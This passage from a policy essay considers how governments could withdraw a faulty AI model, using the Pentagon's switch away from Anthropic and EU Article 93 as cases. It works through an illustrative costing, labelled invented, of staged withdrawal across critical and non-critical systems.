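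Sankar has a commercial reason to say this, because he credits Palantir's growth to customers' ability to switch models. Michael was also defending his own decision when he told Vincent that military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. But an anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could match four hours of work on government systems. The official partly blamed the Pentagon's general AI platform, which doesn't let staff build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison doesn't show that the replacement models were worse.

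Michael thought the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever happened with Anthropic. He mainly worried that the model might fall behind competitors, but keeping several approved models also makes each one easier to withdraw, because the slow work of testing and approving a replacement is already done.

If a fault appears only in the latest version of a model, an earlier version may be an even quicker replacement, because the military has already approved it and its operators already know its mistakes. For the switch to be quick, the military would have to keep the old version installed, or at least approved, after each upgrade. This option couldn't help the Pentagon, which objected to the supplier and not to a particular version.

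A government can also withdraw a model in stages. Suppose 100 systems use a faulty model. Eighty can switch to another model in a day, 15 need 30 days, and five critical ones need 200 days. The fault causes 1 unit of harm per day in each system. Losing the model causes 3 units per day in each critical system and 0.5 in each of the others.

| What the government does | Cost of lost service | Harm from the fault | Total |
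|---|---|---|---|
| Stops all 100 systems at once | 3,265 | 0 | 3,265 |
| Lets each system run until its replacement is ready | 0 | 1,530 | 1,530 |
| Stops 95 at once and lets the five critical ones run | 265 | 1,000 | 1,265 |
| Does the same, but the five can switch in 30 days | 265 | 150 | 415 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a few systems can largely determine the decision. The five critical systems account for most of the cost in the first three rows, so preparing their replacements in advance helps far more than speeding up the other 95. Preparation also helps in an emergency. If the fault caused harm of 10 per day in each system, the government should stop all 100 at once, which would cost 3,265 without preparation but only 715 if the five critical systems could switch in 30 days.

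Article 93 would allow a similar approach. The Commission could ask a provider to stop offering a model to new customers, give existing customers time to move, and then ask for a full withdrawal. If the harm was severe, it could ask for the withdrawal straight away and accept the disruption.

Customers may not always be able to switch to another model, though. The Pentagon had several rivals' models to choose from, but a fault that affected all the leading models would leave customers without a substitute. Capacity could also be a problem. Other companies can absorb one government department, but they might not have enough servers if a model with hundreds of millions of users were withdrawn overnight. The withdrawn model's own servers would be free, so the quickest solution might be for its developer to run an earlier version on them or rent them to competitors.
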